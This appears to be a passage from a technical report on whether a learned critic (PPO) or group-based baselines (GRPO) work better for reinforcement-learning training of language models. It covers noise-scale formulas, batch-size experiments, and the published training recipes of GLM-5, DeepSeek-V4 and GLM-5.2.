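If generation takes 80% of GRPO's compute, as in the terminal-agent runs described earlier, the threshold is 1.2. The critic then pays for itself if GRPO would need over 20% more responses. The threshold gets closer to 1 as responses become more expensive, and it can't exceed 2 even if they are free. (This ignores the critic's preliminary training, and its memory, which can decide whether a run fits on the available GPUs at all.)

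### Bias, noise and batch size

How many more responses GRPO needs depends on the batch size, because a larger batch averages out noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues describe both in terms of the gradient's direction, since optimisers such as Adam largely ignore its length. They use two numbers:

- The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if the two point the same way.
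- The noise scale $v$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

With $B$ responses in a batch, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+v/B}}$$

To see why, write $\mu$ for the method's average gradient. A batch's estimate is $\mu$ plus noise with variance $v\lVert\mu\rVert^2/B$. On average, the noise leaves the estimate's component along the true gradient at $c\lVert\mu\rVert$, but it lengthens the estimate, typically to $\lVert\mu\rVert\sqrt{1+v/B}$. The cosine is therefore about $c/\sqrt{1+v/B}$. When $B$ is much smaller than $v$, quadrupling the batch doubles the cosine. When $B$ is much larger, the cosine is close to $c$ and more responses hardly help.

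If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its alignment is 1, because subtracting the group's mean only shrinks the average update. PPO's alignment is lower if it bootstraps from an imperfect critic, but its noise scale is usually also lower. The table uses invented values: $c = 0.8$ and $v = 200$ for PPO with heavy bootstrapping, $c = 0.95$ and $v = 400$ for PPO with light bootstrapping, and $c = 1$ and $v = 1{,}000$ for GRPO.

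| Batch size | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Setting the cosines of PPO and GRPO equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. For heavy bootstrapping, it is

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{PPO}}^2\, v_{\text{GRPO}} - c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\, v_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\text{PPO}}^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 1{,}000 - 1 \times 200}{1 - 0.64} \approx 1{,}222$$

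For light bootstrapping it is about 5,150.

The critic can stop being worth its compute before that point. GRPO needs 184 responses to match heavily bootstrapped PPO with 64, almost three times as many. But it needs only 1,153 to match PPO with 1,024, which is 13% more and below the 20% threshold. PPO still has the better gradient when both use 1,024 responses, but GRPO can get an equally good one with less compute. GRPO would still need 81% more responses to match lightly bootstrapped PPO.

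Longer tasks can raise the noise scale. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Given the text so far, each term averages zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If each term has an expected squared norm of at most $C$, the sum over $H$ tokens has an expected squared norm of at most $CH$. The reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the response is, so without a baseline the variance of the gradient estimate is also at most $CH$. If the true gradient doesn't change with response length, the upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to $H$.

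This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that long tasks are noisier. But when Wei and colleagues lengthened two simulated control tasks from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on one and from 144 to 4,032 on the other.

### Results on control tasks

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled 16, or fewer in the smallest batches.

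The critic had most of the repairs described in the previous section, including VAPO's length-adjusted λ. The team tried three values of the parameter α in that λ. At α = 0.1, the final reward has almost no weight in the first token's advantage, so PPO bootstraps heavily. The reward keeps about 14% of its weight at α = 0.5 and about 51% at α = 1.5.

Most runs trained small networks on Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, or HalfCheetah, where it makes a jointed figure run. The reward came only at the end of each episode, as in most language-model training. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO led PPO. Marked entries instead show the size from which PPO no longer led, and in those cases the two tied at the largest size.

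| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | 65,536 | 65,536 (tie) | 65,536 (tie) |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | 4,096 | 16,384 (tie) | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | 256 (tie) | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

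GRPO usually needed larger batches on longer tasks and on HalfCheetah, which has six controls, while Pendulum has one. PPO also stayed competitive for longer with less bootstrapping, as the formula predicts. On HalfCheetah, the formula predicted the cosine with a median error of 0.003.

PPO with λ = 1, which doesn't bootstrap, scored almost exactly the same as PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. So in these lightly bootstrapped runs, the critic helped mainly by providing a good baseline at each step, and bootstrapping added little.

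An earlier study also found that critics help on long control tasks. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five tasks, with ten seeds each. On four of the tasks, PPO did substantially better than every method without a critic. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

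De Oliveira and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit. PPO updated the policy after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the methods without a critic waited for whole episodes. HalfCheetah episodes usually last 1,000 steps, so PPO collected about 980 batches in the training budget of a million steps and GRPO about 125. PPO also discounted later rewards in the main comparison, while the other methods didn't, and none of those methods learned HalfCheetah until the researchers added a discount. GRPO's groups were the episodes running in parallel, not repeated attempts from the same starting point. Wei and colleagues avoided these problems, and PPO still did best on the longest HalfCheetah task when it bootstrapped lightly.

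### Results on mathematics and terminal tasks

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The terminal runs are the Qwen3.5-4B sandbox experiments described earlier, in which hidden tests checked the result. Each cell in the table is an average over five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
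|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
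| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With small batches, PPO did better on both kinds of task. In mathematics, with 1,024 or more responses per batch, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with the other two versions of PPO. On the terminal tasks, the critic added up to 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, but all three methods tied at 2,048.

The methods may have tied in mathematics partly because this small model had little left to gain on these benchmarks. GRPO's average didn't improve between 1,024 and 4,096 responses. PPO with α = 1.5 finished slightly ahead of GRPO, 57.5% to 56.8%, on held-out problems from the training collection, where scores were still rising.

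The terminal results come from one training run per cell. The published error bars cover only repeated evaluations of the finished model, so they don't show how much a second training run might differ. Wei and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the policy or the critic.

### Accuracy per GPU-hour

On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 scored 33.8 with 128 trajectories per batch and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 trajectories per batch and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. Pretraining the critic adds about 50 GPU-hours, which brings PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's.

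At 2,048 trajectories, where the methods tied, GRPO used less compute, by the 18–29% mentioned earlier. In mathematics, GRPO's run with 1,024 responses per batch had the highest average of any run, and it used less compute than any run with a larger batch. Wei and colleagues conclude that critics are worth using at small compute budgets but not at large ones.

However, a team doesn't have to use the same batch size for both methods. PPO with α = 1.5 scored 38.8 on the terminal benchmarks with 512 trajectories per batch, about the same as GRPO's 38.9 with four times as many. By that measure, the critic was worthwhile even near the top of the tested range. But on held-out tasks from the training collection, the same PPO run scored 62.3%, while the larger-batch GRPO run scored 70.8%. With only one seed per run, we can't tell from these results where the critic stops being worthwhile.

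All runs on a task also used the same policy learning rate and number of updates, whatever the batch size. A team with a small batch could instead lower the learning rate and train for longer, which would average GRPO's noise over more updates. This might reduce GRPO's disadvantage at small batch sizes, though the extra updates would need more responses.

### Group size or number of prompts?

GRPO doesn't have to generate more text than PPO if it divides the same number of responses among fewer prompts. If small groups work well enough, each batch can still cover many prompts.

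Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that two responses per prompt can be enough for GRPO. With right-or-wrong rewards, the two advantages are +1 and −1 if the rewards differ and 0 if they match. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a correct response has an average advantage of $1-p$, the probability that the other response is wrong. A wrong response has an average advantage of $-p$. Both averages equal the reward minus the true success rate, so on average a group of two avoids the difficulty bias that larger groups get from dividing by the standard deviation. The drawback is that many pairs provide no learning signal because both responses get the same reward. At a success rate of 10%, only 18% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong response.

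Wu and colleagues trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of two and groups of 16. Groups of two achieved 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. But the 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. Based on the reported mean accuracies, groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, and 85% for DS-1.5B, which had the highest MATH-500 score before training. Given 32 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, DS-1.5B solved 47% of them after training with groups of two and 56% after training with groups of 16, a difference of only about three problems.

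Wu and colleagues argue that small groups can give the policy as many chances at hard problems as large ones, because eight groups of two contain as many attempts as one group of 16, and the policy may improve from one group to the next. The argument holds only if the total number of responses is the same, and in their main experiments it wasn't. In a longer run on MATH that replaced uninformative pairs, groups of two did better than groups of 16 and took less time.

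Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied the total budget as well, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. They treated the total number of responses as the product of prompts per batch, responses per prompt (the group size) and number of updates. On problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, with 32 prompts per batch, small groups learned fastest at first and then levelled off. The best group size rose with the budget up to 512, and larger groups, of up to 2,048, did no better.

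On problems that the model solved at most 6% of the time, the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 gave worse results than smaller ones. With very large groups, most responses went to problems that the policy never solved. Smaller groups left compute for more updates on the problems where the policy was making progress. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) similarly objects to using one group size for every prompt, because this can waste responses on easy prompts and provide too few for hard ones.

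Group size mattered more than the number of prompts. On the easier problems, performance varied by 9.2% with the group size and 1.9% with the number of prompts. On the harder problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. In an ablation in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which tested 4 to 32 responses per prompt on 7-billion-parameter models, small groups also did better when compute was limited and large ones did better when it was plentiful. Wu and colleagues' success with groups of two is therefore probably typical of short runs.

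Cheng and colleagues found the same trend with PPO, which doesn't need a group because it has a critic, so a better baseline can't be the only reason large groups help. They argue that training on one problem can undo progress on another, and that more responses per prompt spread the improvement more evenly. They found that small groups left more training problems unsolved for the same amount of compute. If their explanation is right, a team with a large budget may want many responses per prompt even with a critic, and GRPO can then compute its baseline from those responses without generating more.

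### One response per prompt in long agentic tasks

In agentic tasks, even a small group can be a problem, because trajectories for the same prompt can take very different amounts of time. Suppose seven of eight trajectories finish in ten minutes and the last takes an hour. GRPO can't compute any of the advantages until the last one finishes. If training continues on other prompts in the meantime, the policy will have changed by then and the seven early trajectories will be out of date. PPO can train on each trajectory as soon as it ends.

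*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, SAO, around this advantage. SAO samples one trajectory per prompt and uses a critic. The paper compares it with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 128 trajectories per batch for both methods. GRPO's came from 16 prompts with eight attempts each. Both methods ignored tokens whose probability ratios had moved too far, because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps.

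| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |

The mathematics runs, in which the policy could use Python, are stronger evidence than the SWE-Bench Verified result. SAO led by about four points on all four mathematics benchmarks, while the difference on SWE-Bench Verified is 14 of 500 tasks, which could be chance. The methods performed about equally well for roughly the first 400 steps, so a shorter comparison would have missed most of SAO's advantage.

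These results depended on a good critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its 80.4% before reinforcement learning. With VAPO's original recipe, training collapsed after about 90 steps, mainly because the recipe kept using tokens whose probabilities had changed too much.

SAO's lead is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that a critic helps most with small batches, since 128 was also the smallest batch in their terminal experiments. But SAO updates its critic twice per batch, and Hou and colleagues don't report GPU-hours. Their results show that a model can learn more from the same number of trajectories with a critic, but not how much of that gain would remain after accounting for the compute used to train the critic.

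A user who reacts to an answer has usually seen only one, so there is no group to compare it with. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. The policy adapted quickly after each change with a critic, but more slowly when the baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still contained rewards from the old preference.

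An agent's critic can estimate progress after every token or after every turn, meaning one action and the environment's reply. Li and colleagues' Turn-PPO (2026) estimates advantages by turn, and Wei and colleagues cite it as evidence that PPO does better than GRPO for multi-turn agents. Hou and colleagues, however, got better results by token, scoring 89.8% on AIME 2025 after 400 steps, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% for two turn-level versions. Those versions calculated each turn's value from the critic's token predictions, either by averaging them or by using only the last, so the result may not apply to other ways of estimating advantages by turn.

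## Which methods do published training recipes use?

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe using GRPO or a related method for tasks where a rule or a test can check the result. Some open recipes still use DPO before reinforcement learning, but two of the most detailed reports of 2026, on GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, describe no DPO stage. One developer, Z.ai, has gone back to using a critic for long agentic tasks.

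### From DPO to group-based methods

Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It had also tried PPO, but found that DPO took less compute with large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. For Tülu 3, later the same year, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO for general preferences, then PPO, with a critic, on tasks with verifiable rewards. Preference data already come in the pairs that DPO needs, and on verifiable tasks a program can score as many new responses as PPO requires. For OLMo 3 (2025), the institute kept this order but replaced PPO with a method based on GRPO.

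Most developers of reasoning models had moved to group-based methods by then. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Magistral, both from 2025, used versions of GRPO. According to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), later Qwen3 models used GSPO, an Alibaba method that computes one probability ratio per response. When training INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect ignored tokens whose probability ratios had moved too far, and Wei and colleagues adopted that rule in their experiments.

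The table lists seven reinforcement learning stages and two distillation stages. "Reward model" includes any language model that judges responses. Hou and colleagues don't report the settings used for GLM-5.2, so its row describes their published version of SAO, the method it used.

| Model | Date | Stage | Reward | Algorithm | Critic | Reward model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
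| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | Reasoning | Rules | GRPO | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Final stage | Rules and learned scores | GRPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Reasoning | Right or wrong | GRPO | No | For some tasks | No |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Agentic tasks | Tests and answer checks | Group-mean baseline | No | Not disclosed | No |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | General requests | Rules and learned scores | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Not disclosed |
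| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Final stage | Teachers' probabilities | Distillation | No | No | Teachers instead |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | Specialists | Rules, tests and learned scores | GRPO | No | Yes, the policy itself | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | Merging | Teachers' probabilities | Distillation | No | No | Teachers instead |
| GLM-5.2 (SAO) | Jun 2026 | Agentic tasks | Tests and answer checks | PPO-style, one response per prompt | Yes | No | No |

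Group-based methods are the most common choice where rewards are verifiable, but DeepSeek also used GRPO with learned scores in the last stage of R1's training and to train V4's specialist models.

Reference models are becoming less common. Z.ai dropped the KL penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to make the reward improve faster, and MiniMax-M1's CISPO has no such penalty either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions reference models but doesn't give the strength of the penalty.

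The Allen Institute's recipes use DPO before reinforcement learning, but this is not a general rule. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on general requests after the reasoning and agentic stages, and used reinforcement learning for all three. Neither the GLM-5 report nor the DeepSeek-V4 report explains why there is no DPO stage. A likely reason is that DPO mainly avoids the work of generating responses, and a team that has already built the software to generate and score millions of them can add general requests with little extra work.

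### GLM-5 from start to finish

*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai turned a pretrained model into an assistant that can reason, write software and search the web.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on conversations, reasoning problems, and coding and agent tasks, with examples of up to 202,752 tokens. Some agent trajectories contained mistakes, which Z.ai left in the text but excluded from the loss so that the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

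The team then ran GRPO on a roughly even mix of mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools. For mathematics and science, it chose problems that the earlier GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models could. Such hard problems need large groups, because a policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces at least one correct answer in only 34% of groups of eight, but in 81% of groups of 32. Z.ai used groups of 32 and a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts prompts, each update used 1,024 responses. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO matched lightly bootstrapped PPO in mathematics at a batch size of 1,024 responses.

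GLM-5's version of GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation and by response length, two steps that Dr. GRPO removes. It also uses DAPO's upper clipping limit of 1.28, which should have had no effect because training was entirely on-policy.

Like MiniMax, Z.ai had to deal with a mismatch between the probabilities from its generation software and its training software. It used IcePop, which divides the training software's probability for each token by the generation software's. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, it becomes a weight on the token's update. Otherwise the token contributes nothing. For example, if the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training software gives it 0.08, the token gets a weight of 0.8. If the training software gives it 0.04, the ratio is 0.4 and the trainer drops the token.

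GLM-5's attention mechanism made such mismatches more likely. To save computation, it selects 2,048 earlier positions and ignores the rest. Fast selection routines that could give different results for the same input caused performance to collapse after a few steps of reinforcement learning. A slightly slower routine that gave consistent results solved the problem.

For agentic tasks, the team built more than 10,000 software engineering environments from real bug reports and code changes, along with thousands of terminal tasks and a set of difficult web searches. Each trajectory's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation. (The printed objective omits the log-probabilities that these differences should multiply, so it always sums to zero. A later formula includes them.) The loss excluded text returned by the environment, because the policy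 hadn't written it.

Z.ai ran generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, so the policy could be updated several times before a trajectory was finished. For each token, Z.ai compared the current policy's probability with the one recorded during generation, and ignored the token if the two differed too much. This avoided storing the many copies of the model needed to track exact probabilities under every intermediate version. Z.ai also discarded any trajectory that had begun under a version of the policy that was too old.

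Sandbox crashes unrelated to the policy could also leave a group incomplete. If more than half of the group's trajectories survived, the trainer repeated some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it dropped the whole group. In a group of eight, for example, the trainer could count three trajectories twice if five survived, but it would discard four usable trajectories if only four survived. A critic avoids this problem because it can evaluate each surviving trajectory separately.

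General requests came next. Z.ai combined three kinds of reward because each has a different weakness:

- Rules are precise, but cover only what a rule can express.
- Reward models that output a single score give consistent signals, but the policy can exploit their errors.
- Language models that write out a judgment are harder to exploit, but their scores are noisier.

The team also included answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tends to make responses verbose and formulaic.

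Training for one goal can damage skills that the model learned earlier, so the last stage was distillation. The teachers were the finished models from earlier stages. The policy answered prompts from a teacher's own training data, and each token got the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.4 and −1.39 when the teacher gives it 0.05. On average over the policy's own samples, the advantage is minus the KL divergence of the policy from the teacher, so training moves the policy towards the teacher. Every token gets its own advantage without a critic, but this advantage measures agreement with the teacher, not progress towards a reward. It also doesn't require comparing a group of responses, so Z.ai sampled only one response per prompt,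 with a batch size of 1,024.

### DeepSeek-V4: many specialists, one student

DeepSeek made distillation a larger part of its recipe between V3.2 and V4. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it trained specialist models and later ran a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, it trained the specialists in much the same way, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, but replaced the mixed stage with distillation from more than ten specialists into a single model. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and context limits.

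The larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per weight, a critic of the same size would add 25.6 TB of memory to each specialist's training. The report says only that the settings stayed close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work, and doesn't give saving this memory as the reason for using GRPO.

For tasks that no rule can check, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single score. Instead, the policy judges responses against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores. An obvious risk is that the policy will share its judge's blind spots, since they are the same network, and DeepSeek's description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge.

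DeepSeek also avoided the distillation formula that Z.ai used, because it uses only the token that the policy sampled. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes the gradient noisy and training often unstable. At each position, DeepSeek's version compares the policy's and the teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Storing these probabilities would take too much space, so the trainer saves the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

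Upstage, a South Korean developer, followed a similar plan. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using asynchronous reinforcement learning, then distilling twelve specialists into one model with 250 billion parameters. Developers who work this way don't need one algorithm that suits every task, since each specialist can have its own rewards and settings.

### A critic for GLM-5.2

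Four months after GLM-5, Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO with a critic to train GLM-5.2 on agentic tasks. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that the tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group. Presumably this is because a piece from the middle of one attempt has no counterpart in the others, since the attempts have diverged by then.

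Hou and colleagues, whose SAO method was used in GLM-5.2's agentic training, give the other reason described earlier, that a group has to wait for its slowest member. They pretrained SAO's critic on a large amount of data and updated it twice per batch. They also froze its attention layers during reinforcement learning, because those layers produced most of the critic's unusually large gradients.

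SAO's version of GAE skips text from the environment. When the policy runs a command, the next tokens are the command's output, which the policy didn't generate. SAO therefore compares the critic's prediction at the last token of one action with its prediction at the first token of the next action.

The experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B show how much the critic's training matters:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
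|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, critic updated once per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all of the critic's weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with the same rule for ignoring tokens | 93.5 | 70.8 |

SAO falls slightly behind GRPO on BeyondAIME without the second critic update, and behind it on AIME 2025 without the frozen attention layers. VAPO's lead over DAPO also depended on individual components of its recipe.

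Other teams can't easily copy this recipe because Z.ai hasn't released the pretrained critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version of SAO without a pretrained critic. Training with a critic worked better than GRPO on multi-turn agentic tasks but worse on single-turn reasoning, and it lagged well behind GRPO early in training. To fix the slow start, the paper starts with groups of responses, which supply the policy's advantages while the critic learns, and then switches to one response per prompt with GAE. The better results on agentic tasks fit Z.ai's choice to bring back the critic for that work.

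Sampling one response per prompt may not require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method from NVIDIA, uses the mean reward of the batch as the baseline and limits how far the policy can drift over a whole response. Training on Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed stable for 1,450 updates with responses from a policy eight updates old. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and responses four updates old, it stayed stable for 6,000 updates. Stable training doesn't show that FlashREINFORCE learns as much per response as SAO, however. The details of a critic-free method also evidently matter, since Hou and colleagues found that a simple average of past rewards worked badly in place of their critic.

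At least one developer of a major open-weight model has gone back to using a critic, for the kind of task where the case for one is strongest, but one developer's switch isn't enough to show a trend.

### What the reports leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the reinforcement learning algorithms behind their leading models. They may use critics, group-based methods or something else. Most of what is publicly known therefore comes from developers that release their models' weights, and the most detailed 2026 recipes in this report come from two Chinese companies.

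Developers who release a model's weights don't always fully describe how they trained it. The GLM-5 report gives the group size for its reasoning stage but doesn't name the algorithm used for general requests. Release announcements tend to give even less detail. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters but left the training details to a separate technical report.

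Even a complete recipe wouldn't show that its algorithm was the best choice. Teams tend to keep methods that their software already supports, and they often use methods they invented. DeepSeek still uses GRPO, Alibaba uses GSPO, and MiniMax uses CISPO, each of which was developed in-house. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, but SAO's two lead researchers developed it as interns there, so this isn't independent evidence for the method.

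A new model also differs from the previous one in many ways. Between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, Z.ai added the critic, extended the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, and trained on longer tasks. Hou and colleagues' controlled comparisons used the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they don't show how much of GLM-5.2's improvement came from the critic.
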